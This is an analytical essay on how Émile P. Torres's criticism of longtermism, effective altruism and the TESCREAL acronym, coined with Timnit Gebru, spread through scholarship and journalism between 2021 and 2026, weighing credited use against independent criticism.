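# Émile P. Torres's influence on public criticism of longtermism and AI hype

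## The two essays of 2021 and the first replies

Émile P. Torres is a philosopher who writes about human extinction and the people who try to prevent it, and for some years was one of them. In 2017 Torres published a book that introduced existential risk to newcomers and defended the field's general outlook. They also held a visiting post for some months at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk. By 2021 they had turned against that outlook, and they made their case to general readers in two essays signed Phil Torres, published in Current Affairs that July and in Aeon that October.

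The essays criticized effective altruism (EA), a movement that tries to use evidence and calculation to do the most good. Longtermism developed within EA. Longtermists believe that improving the long-term future is a key moral priority, and the strong version of their view is that it is the overriding one. The philosopher William MacAskill proposed the word "longtermism" in 2017, but much of the thinking is older and comes from Nick Bostrom, who coined "existential risk" in 2002 and founded the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford in 2005. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of permanently losing most of humanity's future potential. By this definition, a permanent worldwide tyranny counts even if it kills no one, but a war that kills billions does not count if the survivors eventually rebuild.

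Many people criticised longtermism after 2021, and some had done so before, so criticism that resembles Torres's is poor evidence that Torres caused it. The best evidence of influence is credited use, where a text names Torres or cites their work as the source of a point. Using a term Torres coined is weaker evidence. A writer who uses TESCREAL, the acronym Torres later coined with the computer scientist Timnit Gebru, without naming Torres or drawing on their arguments may have adopted only the label. Independent criticism, which makes a similar point with no sign of having taken it from Torres, shows no influence. It does show that other people could make the point without Torres, which matters for how much the debate owed to Torres.

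### The argument in Current Affairs

Torres begins *The Dangerous Ideas of "Longtermism" and "Existential Risk"* (Current Affairs, 2021) with a remark by Jaan Tallinn, the Skype co-founder and a large donor to research on existential risk. Tallinn had told CNBC that climate change "is not going to be an existential risk unless there's a runaway scenario". Torres thinks longtermism, a moral theory, explains this view better than Tallinn's wealth does, and spends most of the essay criticizing that theory.

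Bostrom calculated that 10^23 biological humans could exist if humanity settled the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes our own. His later estimate, which counts conscious beings in computer simulations, is 10^58. Torres then offers a choice between lifting 1 billion living people out of extreme poverty and benefiting 0.00000000001 percent of those 10^23 future people. That percentage amounts to 10 billion people, ten times as many, so Torres says a longtermist who wants to do the most good should help the future people instead of the poor.

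The sum is right, but the example favors the future by assuming that the benefit per person is comparable and that the giver can deliver it to people who will live millions of years from now. Nobody can be sure of that, so the argument relies on expected value, which is the size of a benefit multiplied by the probability of bringing it about. Torres takes a case from the Oxford philosophers Hilary Greaves and MacAskill, who suppose that "only" 10^14 lives are still to come. Cutting the risk of extinction by one millionth of one percentage point would then be worth as much as saving a million lives (10^14 × 10^-8 = 10^6). Torres imagines Greaves and MacAskill in front of two buttons, one that saves a million actual people and one that reduces the risk by this amount, and says they would have to flip a coin.

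The two buttons are equally good only if creating a new person is worth as much as saving an existing one. Torres finds that premise absurd, and anyone who agrees can ignore the rest of the arithmetic.

Present suffering seems less important to those who accept longtermism. Greaves and MacAskill write that, when evaluating actions, one can often ignore in the first instance all effects within 100 or even 1,000 years, and that short-run effects "act as little more than tie-breakers". Most of the harm from climate change falls within that period. Torres also quotes lines from Bostrom that sound worse outside a philosophy paper than in one. Bostrom calls the World Wars and the Black Death "mere ripples on the surface of the great sea of life", and describes a collapse of global civilisation from which humanity recovers as "a giant massacre for man, a small misstep for mankind".

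In the last step, Torres asks whether any means, however harmful, would be off limits if the end were worth 10^58 happy lives. They take the worry from the Swedish scholar Olle Häggström, whose example they quote in the Aeon essay. The head of the CIA tells the president that a lunatic at an unknown location in Germany is building a doomsday weapon, with a one-in-a-million chance of wiping out humanity. On the smallest population figure in the Current Affairs essay, 10^14 future lives, that chance amounts to an expected loss of 100 million lives. This is more than Germany's population of about 83 million, so a president who accepts the calculation could decide to bomb the whole country.

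A careful longtermist would answer that the president has left things out, above all the chance that a nuclear strike on Germany starts a wider war and so raises the risk of extinction. That seems correct, but it is an uncomfortable defence because it protects the Germans only as long as the side effects of killing them are bad enough. A limit on what one may do to people, regardless of the total benefit, would rule out the strike more firmly, and Torres acknowledges that some longtermists had recently proposed such limits. The essay warns about what longtermist reasoning would permit a powerful person to do, and gives no example of anyone who committed violence for longtermist reasons.

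Torres writes that people matter equally no matter when they live, and advises readers to "care about the long term" without being longtermists.

### Singer's credit

Within three months, Peter Singer credited Torres in his column "The Hinge of History", which Common Dreams (2021) carried on 10 October. Singer is the ethicist whose work inspired effective altruism, so his agreement carried some weight. The column discusses a blog post by Holden Karnofsky of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy about the possibility that our century determines whether life spreads through the galaxy. Singer allows that this could be true and asks what one should do about it. "As Phil Torres has pointed out", he writes, viewing the world through longtermism and existential risk can shrink every problem short of extinction "to almost nothing", and can give a rationale for almost anything that improves the odds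 of survival. Aeon did not publish Torres's essay until 19 October, so the credit must be for earlier work.

Singer also draws comparisons with communism and Nazism, with the disclaimer that no current proponent would condone atrocities. His mild conclusion is that we should reduce the risk of extinction but favour means that also help people alive now or in the near future.

It is harder to say how far Torres changed Singer's mind. In a 2015 book, Singer had already complained that Bostrom's description of some charitable giving as frittering resources away on "feel-good projects" was "harsh language" for donations to the global poor. Torres quotes that complaint in the Current Affairs essay. So Singer had made part of the criticism on his own six years earlier, and in 2021 he seems to have taken from Torres a sharper and more general way of putting it.

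Torres's 2023 book *Human Extinction*, as the Observer reported in July of that year, quotes Singer making the same point about shrinking problems. Singer's 2021 column names Torres as the source of that point, so it adds no independent support, though a reader who sees the quotation in the book will naturally count two philosophers who reached the same conclusion. The 2015 passage does add one independent voice, but on a narrower point. The column is still worth something as an endorsement, because a leading utilitarian who was under no obligation to mention Torres found the argument good enough to repeat under his own name.

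### What Aeon added

The second essay, *Against longtermism*, was harsher. In it, Torres called the worldview "quite possibly the most dangerous secular belief system in the world today", arguing that putting humanity's potential above everything else could "nontrivially increase" the probability that people alive now or in the near future suffer extreme harm. That argument does not fully support the claim. Many ideologies nontrivially increase the probability of extreme harm, and ranking longtermism above nationalism, for example, would require comparing the two. The argument about potential includes no such comparison, so the claim relies heavily on "quite possibly".

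Some of the new material only makes the old point more vivid. On the cosmic view, a climate catastrophe that cut the human population by 75 percent for two thousand years would be like a 90-year-old having stubbed a toe at the age of two. Torres also made two substantive additions. They divided "potential" into three parts: transhumanism (the project of enhancing humans into something better), expansion into space, and a moral view close to total utilitarianism, on which the best outcome has the greatest sum of wellbeing. They also argued that longtermism is self-defeating, because the advanced technology it needs to fill the galaxy is far more likely to kill us first.

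### The dispute over quotations

Effective altruists replied mainly on their own forum, and much of what they wrote was about how Torres used quotations. The most complete reply to the two essays, *Response to Recent Criticisms of Longtermism*, accuses Torres of repeatedly leaving out context that readers needed to interpret a quoted sentence. Only some of these objections are valid.

The best known objection concerns Bostrom's statement that "priority number one, two, three and four should … be to reduce existential risk", which Torres uses in both essays. The sentence comes from a 2003 paper and begins "For standard utilitarians". Bostrom was working out what one ethical theory implies, and according to the reply he does not hold that theory. The original supports the objection, because Torres's quotation starts after the qualifier, though the ellipsis omits only the word "consequently".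 Bostrom later considers a different utilitarian, whose obligations are mainly to people who exist or will exist anyway. For this person, existential risk is "a very important but not completely dominating concern" if nobody now living will get to enjoy the settled galaxy.

So Torres should have kept the qualifier, but restoring it changes less than the reply suggests. The 2003 paper also says that anyone who adds up welfare across people and does not discount the future has reason to mourn the unlived lives, not only utilitarians. And *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026), written from a longtermist perspective, attributes to Bostrom the principle that reducing existential risk should be the sole priority of altruists who are impartial about time. It argues that the principle is wrong because many actions can shape the far future in other ways. Torres did not invent Bostrom's single-minded focus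 on existential risk, but did make it look like a requirement for being a longtermist.

The "small misstep for mankind" line, from Bostrom's *The Future of Humanity* (2009), is a clearer case against Torres, who quoted it to show how lightly Bostrom's outlook lets one take a collapse of civilisation. Torres omitted the next sentence, which *Response to Recent Criticisms of Longtermism* restores. That sentence distinguishes such a collapse from an existential catastrophe and then adds that "perhaps we should simply view both as unimaginably bad outcomes". It bears directly on Torres's point and tentatively contradicts it.

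Häggström's complaint is also fair, at least about the first essay. He supports longtermism and offered the German example as a warning about how not to apply it, but a reader of the Current Affairs essay would take him for an opponent. In Aeon, Torres did mention that Häggström "tends otherwise to speak favourably of longtermism", adding that they found this perplexing.

The reply goes too far in calling Torres's use of a passage from Nick Beckstead's 2013 doctoral thesis a "particularly egregious example of selective quotation". The passage contains the sentence that did longtermism the most damage in these essays. Beckstead wrote that saving a life in a rich country now seemed to him substantially more important than saving one in a poor country, other things being equal, because richer countries innovate more and their workers are more productive. The Current Affairs essay quotes the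 passage at length, including "other things being equal" and the remark that by ordinary humanitarian standards the lives matter about equally, so the quotation itself is sound.

Torres wrote that on Beckstead's view we should "care more about people in rich countries", and that a critic might say longtermism supports white supremacy. Beckstead's claim was about knock-on effects and leaves the worth of people in rich and poor countries equal. It also assumed other things were equal, but a donation goes much further in a poor country. Beckstead joined Giving What We Can in 2010, when it dealt only with global poverty, and gave thousands of dollars to poverty charities on a student income of about $20,000. Still, the sentence is in his thesis. A theory that makes the value of rescuing someone depend on their country's productivity invites the question Torres asked, though Torres answered it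 much too quickly.

### Climate change and the charge of indifference

In the Current Affairs essay, Torres quotes and explains Tallinn's condition about a runaway scenario, but then drops it when asking why Tallinn "thinks that climate change isn't an existential risk". In Aeon, Torres attributes the belief to Tallinn's "adherence to the longtermist ideology". But one can reach Tallinn's conclusion from a definition of existential risk and an estimate of how bad warming could get, without any view on the moral weight of the far future.

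Torres was right that Tallinn's estimate came from a longtermist. *These are the 3 existential threats for humanity* (2021), the Greek news site Protothema's summary of the CNBC interview, reports that Tallinn cited a book by the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord, which puts the chance of extinction from climate change below 1 percent. Ord's figure for existential catastrophe from climate change is 1 in 1,000, against 1 in 10 for superintelligent machines. But this figure is a claim about the world that can be challenged on its method, and its accuracy doesn't depend on whether longtermism is true.

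*Response to Recent Criticisms of Longtermism* also says that Torres confuses not calling climate change an existential risk with not caring about it. Longtermists ask where an additional dollar does the most good, and by the reply's figures philanthropists already give $5 billion to $9 billion a year to climate work, while longtermist causes receive about $200 million. Someone can give climate work low priority for additional donations and still want society to spend far more on it. Halstead (2023) later cared enough about the subject to write a whole report on it, *Climate Change Longtermism*, though he too singles out the outcomes with persistent effects, such as extinction, collapse and prolonged stagnation.

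This leaves Torres with a narrower but sound point, that longtermists rank climate change lower than most people concerned about it would, partly because of their theory. But "insouciant", the word Torres chose in Aeon, is a claim about their feelings. Torres had also made the charge hard to answer by arguing in advance that some effective altruists wanted to talk about the climate for the sake of the movement's reputation. For a reader who accepts that argument, no amount of work on climate change can count against the charge.

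### Techno-utopianism and longtermism

Effective altruists also charged Torres with attacking a techno-utopian strand of thought and calling it longtermism. *Response to Recent Criticisms of Longtermism* describes transhumanism as a fringe view among longtermists, many of whom would be content with a flourishing humanity that never left Earth. Ord wants a "long reflection", a period in which humanity works out what it values before doing anything irreversible. According to the reply, when Bostrom and Ord warn against keeping humanity as it is forever, they are objecting to the permanence.

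The objection is right as a matter of definition, because the claim that the long-term future is a key moral priority doesn't commit anyone to simulated minds. But Bostrom wrote that permanently foreclosing such a transformation of human nature might itself be an existential catastrophe. This goes further than keeping options open, because it implies that the transformation may be worth a great deal. Torres identified a real view in two of the most cited authors in the field, but then attributed it to everyone else.

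Besides labels, Torres and the reply's author disagree about whether it matters that future people come to exist, which no quotation could settle. The author uses "potential" as shorthand for people, the billions who would never hear music or laugh at a joke if humanity died out. A nuclear war that killed 99 percent of humanity would leave survivors who might rebuild over thousands of years, but one that killed everyone would mean that nobody ever lived again, and the author considers that absence a further tragedy on top of the deaths. Torres gives people who will exist the same weight as people who do, but rejects the idea that we owe it to the cosmos to fill it with more of them. The reply ends by calling Torres a longtermist in all but name, because they care about extinction and the far future. That is true only if longtermism is defined so broadly that the definition leaves out the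 point in dispute.

The replies conceded a fair amount. *Response to Recent Criticisms of Longtermism* grants that longtermists put fewer resources into climate change than into AI or biosecurity, that many of them are utilitarians, and that it is an open question whether longtermism lends itself to justifying atrocities more than other ideologies do. Haydn Belfield had conceded more before either essay appeared. In *Response to Phil Torres' 'The Case Against Longtermism'*, a reply to Torres's self-published mini-book, he allowed that many of its criticisms of Bostrom "strike true". But he held that newer versions of the view, especially Ord's but also Greaves and MacAskill's, do not face the same challenges. That is plausible for some of the rhetoric, but less plausible for the playing down of present problems, because Greaves and MacAskill, not Bostrom, wrote the line about tie-breakers.

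## The TESCREAL argument and its use by scholars

Torres criticized longtermism in the 2021 essays, and by 2023 had widened the criticism to seven philosophies with Timnit Gebru, who is known for her research on bias in AI systems. Gebru had proposed that they write a paper together about eugenics and artificial general intelligence (AGI), which means AI with the full range of human cognitive abilities, though definitions vary. A draft existed in 2023, and the journal First Monday published the paper in April 2024. The acronym TESCREAL, which came out of their work on the paper, spread well before it was published.

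During an online event in 2023, Truthdig's *What’s Behind the Race to Create Artificial General Intelligence?*, the two described how they arrived at the acronym. Their draft kept getting stuck on introductions. Torres's example was Nick Bostrom, who is a transhumanist, took part in the Extropian movement in the 1990s, expects the singularity, is a close colleague of the leading modern cosmist, has close ties to rationalists and effective altruists, and helped found longtermism. Repeating this for every person in the paper was unmanageable, so they reduced the list to its initials, in roughly the order in which the movements appeared:

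- Transhumanism: the project of using technology to radically enhance human beings.
- Extropianism: the first organized transhumanist movement, which formed around Max More's Extropy Institute in the early 1990s.
- Singularitarianism: the expectation that an AI able to improve itself will quickly become far more intelligent than any human.
- Cosmism: in the modern version of the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, the hope of spreading through space and re-engineering the universe itself.
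- Rationalism: the programme of an online community around the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, which tries to improve human reasoning.
- Effective altruism: the movement in which longtermism developed.
- Longtermism: the view that Torres had attacked in 2021.

The acronym suits Bostrom because he fits almost every ideology it lists. It is less informative about someone who fits only one. In *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, Brennan asks whether the label is informative at all.

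### The argument in First Monday

In *The TESCREAL Bundle* (2024), Gebru and Torres ask why so many people in AI treat AGI as an unquestioned goal, and argue that the thinking behind it is rooted in Anglo-American eugenics. Jaiswal's (2025) summary, which the Montreal AI Ethics Institute published under the same title, follows the argument section by section.

The TESCREAL argument starts with two waves of eugenics. From Francis Galton onwards, eugenicists tried to change the population over generations by encouraging some people to have children and preventing others from doing so. Later eugenicists hoped that genetic engineering and other technologies could change people within a single generation. Transhumanism connects the two waves, because some early eugenicists wondered why they should stop at the best possible human. The biologist Julian Huxley, who popularised the word "transhumanism"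 in 1957, became president of the British Eugenics Society two years later.

Gebru and Torres then note that the same names recur across the seven movements, and that current and former billionaires have put tens of billions of dollars into them. They link the movements to AGI through Goertzel, who popularized the term with a 2007 book and also wrote a cosmist manifesto. Gebru said at the Truthdig event that Goertzel wants AGI because he wants to create posthumans, and that she was surprised by how direct this connection was. But she also said that he "wasn't super influential" in her part of the field. If so, his motives explain much more about where the term came from than about why thousands of researchers took up the goal.

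Gebru and Torres also claim that the prejudices of the old eugenicists persist in the newer movements. They quote remarks by leading figures and point to an emphasis on IQ and to support for the work of Charles Murray, a political scientist notorious for his writing on race and intelligence. Torres had already been collecting such material for the series *Eugenics in the Twenty-First Century*, which began on Truthdig in January 2023 and opens with a racist email that Bostrom wrote as a student in 1996 and has since apologised for. Bostrom's 2002 paper on existential risk also lists "dysgenic pressures", the worry that less intelligent people have more children, though he added that other developments would make the issue moot long before it mattered. Such evidence shows that some influential people held or tolerated ugly views, but whether it shows an inheritance from eugenics is much disputed.

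People in the bundle expect AGI to bring utopia if its values match ours and think it may well kill everyone if they don't. Gebru and Torres call these beliefs "two sides of the same coin", because both make AGI the most important technology in history and give believers a reason to build it before someone worse does. Gebru illustrated this with the history of the AI companies. Elon Musk and Peter Thiel funded DeepMind. After Google bought it, Musk and others became worried and founded OpenAI. Some of OpenAI's staff then decided that it was not careful enough and left to found Anthropic, which took hundreds of millions of dollars from Sam Bankman-Fried, the cryptocurrency entrepreneur and effective altruist.

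This is the most persuasive part of the paper's history. People who feared AGI repeatedly founded companies to build it, and ordinary commercial ambition doesn't fully account for that. But it would be enough that the founders thought AGI was possible, enormously valuable, and dangerous in the wrong hands. A person could believe all of this without being influenced by Galton, so a reader can accept the paper's account of the founders' motives while rejecting its account of where their ideas came from. Gebru and Torres partly allow for this, since they say that the ideologies drive the race even though many people who work on AGI don't subscribe to them.

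Gebru and Torres then turn from history to engineering. In the paper's abstract, which the Center for Genetics and Society reprinted, they contrast systems that have specific applications with "undefined systems" such as AGI, which "cannot be appropriately tested for safety". They call such systems "unscoped". An engineer who builds software to transcribe medical dictation knows roughly what input to expect and what counts as an error, and can measure how often errors occur. Nobody can specify the inputs and errors this way for a system that should do anything anyone asks.

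Taken strictly, the claim is too strong. Developers can learn something useful by testing a general system for particular dangers, such as whether it helps a novice make a biological weapon. But they cannot clear the system for every use, including uses nobody has thought of, and companies sell these systems for nearly every use. The argument therefore supports a limit on what safety tests can establish, but it does not show that the tests are useless.

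Gebru and Torres add that building such systems consumes vast resources, that the datasets are too large to document properly, and that both problems mostly harm marginalized groups. They also object to the word "safety", because a company that presents AGI as a safety problem can call itself a safety organization while it releases unsafe products and gathers power. They recommend giving up on the "everything system" and building well-defined tools for tasks that have safety protocols. None of these arguments depends on the seven ideologies.

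### What Gebru brought

Gebru contributed to the history in the argument as well as the engineering, and the question about eugenics was hers. She told the Truthdig audience that she approached Torres because she wanted to write about how eugenic thought influenced the AGI movement, from why people want to build AGI to what they imagine it will do. Torres had written about longtermist authors for years. Gebru said that she read such authors' books only when she absolutely had to, and that she had not known what cosmism was before she and Torres started. She also said that others had already written about eugenics and AI from different angles.

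The engineering argument seems to be mostly Gebru's. In an interview with the AI Now Institute, she criticizes the "one giant model" approach, which replaces tools built for a definite purpose with a large model whose task nobody has properly defined. She and several colleagues had earlier proposed that every dataset come with a datasheet explaining how it was made and what it is suitable for. Both the criticism and the proposal reflect the idea that people should know what something is for before they release it.

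Gebru also brought readers from AI ethics, whose researchers study present harms such as bias, labour exploitation and concentrated power, and already followed her work. In 2021 she had co-authored *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, a well-known paper about the harms of large language models, and by her own account Google fired her over concerns she had raised. Torres credits her with frequently mentioning the "TESCREAL" ideologies on social media. When a computer scientist cites "Gebru and Torres", the citation is therefore evidence of the pair's influence, and it's often impossible to say how much Torres would have had alone.

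### Uses before publication

Some scholars cited the work before it appeared in a journal. *Artificial Intelligence and Aesthetic Judgment* (2023) cites a conference talk that Gebru gave that year, with the note "on work with Émile P. Torres". The use is slight, but it credits Torres and shows that the work first reached other researchers as a talk.

Neşe Devenot used the TESCREAL label in a December 2023 article on the hype around psychedelics and AI. Devenot applied it to financial and tech elites who, Devenot argues, promote psychedelic drugs as mental health treatments for profit and increase inequality in doing so. Gina Helfrich used the term in March 2024, a month before the First Monday paper, when arguing against the phrase "frontier AI". Scholars with quite different concerns therefore found the term useful. But writing about drug marketing and terminology gave them little occasion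 to check whether the seven ideologies share a common origin, so their work extends the idea's reach without adding support for it.

Torres's influence on the philosopher Alice Crary is harder to establish. In *The toxic ideology of longtermism* (2023), published a year before the First Monday paper, Crary reaches several of Torres's conclusions: longtermists neglect present suffering, treat climate change too lightly, and reason in a way that offers "frighteningly few safeguards" against atrocity. She mentions Beckstead's claim about saving lives in rich countries, which Torres had publicized in 2021, and says that some prominent longtermists favour bio-enhancement "reminiscent of twentieth-century eugenics".

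Crary may have taken some of her examples from Torres, but her main argument is her own. Torres follows the longtermists' calculations to an absurd result and then rejects one of their premises. In *The toxic ideology of longtermism*, Crary denies that the calculations mean anything. She argues that nobody can see what is wrong with racism or colonial dispossession by measuring wellbeing from an abstract "point of view of the universe", because recognizing an injustice requires knowing its history. She therefore calls the puzzles of population ethics "self-inflicted injuries" that philosophers should dissolve rather than solve. She names neither Torres nor TESCREAL in making this argument. It extends her earlier criticism of effective altruism, which she accused of "perpetuating the institutions that reliably produce the ills they address", as quoted in The New Republic's *The Heavy Price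 of Longtermism*. Her argument goes further than Torres's, since it would count against effective altruism even if longtermism did not exist.

### Uses after publication

In February 2025 sixteen researchers, including Margaret Mitchell, who also co-wrote the Stochastic Parrots paper, argued that AI researchers should stop organizing their field around AGI. Their paper, *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (Blili-Hamelin, Graziul et al., 2025), describes six "traps" that talk of AGI makes worse. One is the illusion that everyone means the same thing by "AGI". Another, "generality debt", is relying on a system's flexibility to put off deciding what it is for. They recommend pursuing several specific goals at once.

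This is close to what Gebru and Torres recommend, but Blili-Hamelin and colleagues cite the First Monday paper only in passing when they set out the problem. They cite it with three other works when they say that researchers contest the motives and scientific standing of claims about AGI, and with seven others on incentives and hype cycles. Their argument does not depend on either citation, because it rests on problems of measurement and research design that other people had described.

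*Whose Safety?* (Silva, 2026), written with Serena Oduro and released in November 2026, relies far more on the citation. It examines how AI safety, the research community that tries to keep advanced AI from causing catastrophe, deals with harm to Black people. Silva and Oduro report that Gebru and Torres trace much of the movement's intellectual lineage to first-wave eugenics, and conclude in the next sentence that the neglect of anti-Blackness "is not an accident, then". That conclusion depends on the lineage being true, but Silva and Oduro treat it as settled history and offer no further evidence.

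They used language models to classify the abstracts of 69,290 papers from ten leading conferences between 2020 and 2025. Safety papers grew from 0.5 percent of the total to 6.4 percent. Only 11 percent of safety papers mention harms that affect society directly, compared with 78 percent of ethics papers. Of the 2,182 safety papers, 8 mention race and none makes it a central topic.

That last result is partly due to how the categories were defined. Each paper could belong to only one, and Silva and Oduro defined ethics as research on harms "such as discrimination", so a paper mainly about racial discrimination would normally be classified as ethics and could not count as a safety paper about race. This problem mostly doesn't affect another of their findings, that only 3 of the 254 papers in the whole collection that focus on race describe racial harm in the vocabulary of safety.

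Even so, the study does not test the TESCREAL thesis or claim to. Its predictions come from the philosopher Sylvia Wynter, who argues that the modern West mistook one kind of person, the white bourgeois man, for humanity as a whole. Its figures would also fit a general neglect of race in technical AI research. Fifty-five percent of the race-focused papers appeared at the three ethics conferences, which leaves about 114 among roughly 67,600 papers at the machine-learning and language conferences. Researchers in most of those areas neglect race despite having no connection to transhumanism. Supporting the claim about descent would require evidence that safety researchers neglect race more than comparable technical researchers do, and that those closest to the seven movements neglect it most.

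A citation count for the First Monday paper would hide these differences. It would give equal weight to Blili-Hamelin and colleagues, who could do without the paper, Silva and Oduro, who rely on it, and a critic who cited it in order to reject it. It would also credit Torres with citations from people who read the paper because of Gebru. *TESCREAL*, an entry that Torres later wrote for Oxford University Press, suggests that an academic publisher considered the term established enough to explain, but it should not count as another scholar's endorsement, since Torres is one of the two people who coined the term.

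### What others had already said

Much of the paper's case about present harms comes from research that predates the collaboration and did not rely on Torres. Silva and Oduro recount that AI ethics grew out of studies of systems in use. In 2018 Joy Buolamwini and Gebru showed that face analysis software made more errors for some combinations of race and gender than for others. A year later Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues found that a health algorithm referred too few Black patients for extra care. The Stochastic Parrots paper followed in 2021.

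The Social Science Research Council traces the comparison with religion to Robert Geraci, a scholar of religion who in 2008 published a study of "Apocalyptic AI" and the promise of a machine-made paradise. Gebru and Torres added the claim that such hopes and fears explain the behaviour of particular companies and donors.

The two lines of criticism came together publicly in March 2023. In an open letter, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with existential risk, asked laboratories to pause work on systems more powerful than GPT-4, citing the Stochastic Parrots paper in support. Gebru, Mitchell, Emily Bender and Angelina McMillan-Major objected in a joint reply, *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots*, published by Gebru's research institute, DAIR. They wanted regulators to focus on transparency, accountability and exploitative labour practices. Mitchell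 told Reuters, in *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*, that ignoring active harms is "a privilege that some of us don't have".

One passage in the statement sounds like Torres. In it, the four writers call the institute longtermist and associate it with a future of enhanced posthumans, space colonies and trillions of digital people. Gebru was already working with Torres by then, so the description may well have come from that collaboration. But in the passages that Fox Business quotes in *Tech experts slam letter calling for AI pause that cited their research*, the four credit only their own 2021 paper, which they say was the source of some of the letter's better recommendations. The statement is weak evidence of Torres's influence on AI ethics as a field, because the four had their own reasons to reject the letter and one of them was Torres's co-author.

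Mollie Gleiberman's *Effective Altruism and the Strategic Ambiguity of "Doing Good"* (University of Antwerp, 2023) offers the best independent support for any part of the TESCREAL history. Gleiberman used the effective altruism movement's own writings to argue that it had operated on two levels from the beginning. Newcomers and the general public heard about global poverty, while the core community was already occupied with an agenda from transhumanist circles, above all Bostrom's and Yudkowsky's. If Gleiberman is right, these documents support grouping effective altruism and longtermism with transhumanism. The finding does not extend to eugenics, and it has little bearing on Extropians or cosmists.

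Crary has since come to a similar view. Her 2023 essay presented longtermism as an outgrowth of effective altruism, but in an April 2026 lecture in Delft, *How philosophers are giving ideological cover to big AI*, she concluded that "Longtermism comes before not after EA" (Crary, 2026). She starts from the Extropians' email list, which Bostrom joined as a graduate student, and follows the ideas through his institute at Oxford to Toby Ord and William MacAskill. She also notes that Yudkowsky was writing about "effective altruism" in 2007, four years before Ord and MacAskill gave their movement that name.

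Nearly every step of this appears in Gebru and Torres's account, but the lecture mentions neither Torres nor TESCREAL. Crary could have assembled it from Bostrom's papers and old blog posts, several of which she links to. She could equally have picked it up from a debate in which, by 2026, the story was familiar enough that speakers no longer thought to cite a source.

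## How journalists and political writers used Torres's criticism

Torres's role in press coverage is easier to trace than their role in academic debate because journalists usually name the people they quote. In 2022 Torres wrote some of the coverage, and by November reporters were using Torres as a source. Columnists began using the word TESCREAL in the spring of 2023. Several used it to explain the politics of very rich men in California, although Gebru and Torres had coined it to explain why laboratories pursue AGI.

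### Torres as author and source in 2022

William MacAskill's book *What We Owe the Future* put longtermism in the news in August 2022, and Elon Musk called it a "close match for my philosophy". Torres responded in Salon on 20 August. In a passage that Ethical Psychology (2022) reposted, they set aside how "bizarre and dangerous" the ideology was and turned to the community it came from, starting with Nick Bostrom. Torres's 2021 essays had mostly followed an argument to its conclusion. In Salon, Torres wrote about a group of people and their connections, which is also the approach behind the acronym TESCREAL.

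Effective altruists repeated their earlier complaint. The person who posted *Thoughts on Emile P. Torres' new article* on their forum thought much of the criticism consisted of "cherry-picked statements", but had read nothing else by Torres and wanted to see the strongest version of the criticism.

Torres (2022) next criticized the book's treatment of climate change in *What “longtermism” gets wrong about climate change*, which the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, the magazine that sets the Doomsday Clock, published on 22 November. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2022) told its newsletter subscribers that MacAskill and a new movement did not consider climate change an existential threat, and that Torres found this "a dangerous claim".

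Readers disputed the article in the comments below it. Torres had written that longtermist writing on climate change leaves people with "a rosy picture of the climate crisis". One reader showed that "rosy" was the wrong word by quoting the sources Torres had used. 80,000 Hours, the careers organisation MacAskill co-founded, had warned that climate change could "destabilise society, destroy ecosystems, put millions into poverty", and John Halstead had called it one of the most important problems in the world.

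But another comment supported Torres on a substantive point. MacAskill had guessed that farming would remain possible even with fifteen degrees of warming, because temperatures in most regions would stay below the lethal limit for crops. The commenter replied that maize and rice lose nearly all their yield if temperatures reach about 30 to 34°C while they flower, well below the lethal limit of about 45 to 47°C. If the commenter is right, MacAskill made a serious mistake in a book that reassured readers about food, and Torres was right to attack the passage.

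Someone who had apparently worked on the book also objected to Torres's claim that five of the experts thanked in it were never consulted. This person said the team had told the Bulletin before publication that it had contacted at least four of them and had mistakenly thanked one who had no time to advise. That is one side's account, and the team could have contacted experts without consulting them. Still, if the editors had the team's answer, they should have printed it beside the claim.

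Torres was also a source for two other publications that month. Linda Kinstler drew on Torres for "The good delusion: has effective altruism broken bad?", which The Economist's 1843 magazine published on 15 November. Gian Volpicelli did the same for a Politico article on 24 November about the Future of Life Institute's lobbying in Europe. Torres's past was relevant to both articles, since they had left the effective altruism movement and had once written for the institute. Torres says the institute threw them out and removed their articles after they turned against techno-optimism and argued for a moratorium on AI development.

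### FTX as a rival explanation

The timing of FTX's collapse makes Torres's influence look larger than it was. Sam Bankman-Fried's cryptocurrency exchange filed for bankruptcy on 11 November 2022. Bankman-Fried was effective altruism's most famous donor and said he had set out to get rich to give the money away. Reporters would have written harsh articles about the movement that month even if Torres had published nothing.

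Much of that coverage had little to do with the far future. For the New York magazine article *Is Effective Altruism Now Defective?*, van Zuylen-Wood (2022) sat in a Manhattan bar with effective altruists. Their local director was wondering what role the movement had played in the collapse, and whether the collapse would ruin its finances and reputation. A journalist could tell this story of fraud and good intentions without mentioning longtermism. The New Atlantis later linked the movement's loss of standing to two things that did not involve Torres, Bankman-Fried and a Time article in which Eliezer Yudkowsky called for worldwide limits on AI, enforceable by airstrikes on rogue data centres.

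FTX's collapse probably helped Torres more than Torres's criticism hurt effective altruism. After the collapse, editors wanted critics who knew the movement from the inside, and Torres had already been publishing criticism for more than a year. Kinstler's article may be an exception. It came out four days after the bankruptcy, and magazine features usually take longer than that, so she had probably started it before the collapse.

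### The acronym in the press, May to August 2023

Events in 2023 gave the press another reason to be interested in Torres's criticism. OpenAI released GPT-4 in March, and the Future of Life Institute published its call for a pause the same month. In May, Sam Altman and other heads of AI companies signed a statement that put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Journalists wanted to know why people would build something they thought could kill everyone. Gebru and Torres already had an explanation, based on a group of ideologies they called TESCREAL.

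In June 2023, Torres wrote in *The Acronym Behind Our Wildest AI Dreams and Nightmares* that the Financial Times, Business Insider and VentureBeat had all "used or investigated the word" TESCREAL. The fullest early treatment was Dave Troy's *Understanding TESCREAL*, a column published in The Washington Spectator on 1 May. Troy credits Gebru at the start and both Gebru and Torres near the end. He says he had "independently identified these overlaps over the last few years" and thanks the two for providing a shorthand.

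Troy may have noticed some of the overlaps himself, but eight months earlier he had also talked to Torres in *Against Longtermism with Émile Torres* (2022), an episode of the podcast *Dave Troy Presents* that runs more than an hour and a half. The episode's description uses Torres's phrase from Aeon about the most dangerous secular belief systems. Troy's column is therefore poor evidence that someone else reached Torres's view independently.

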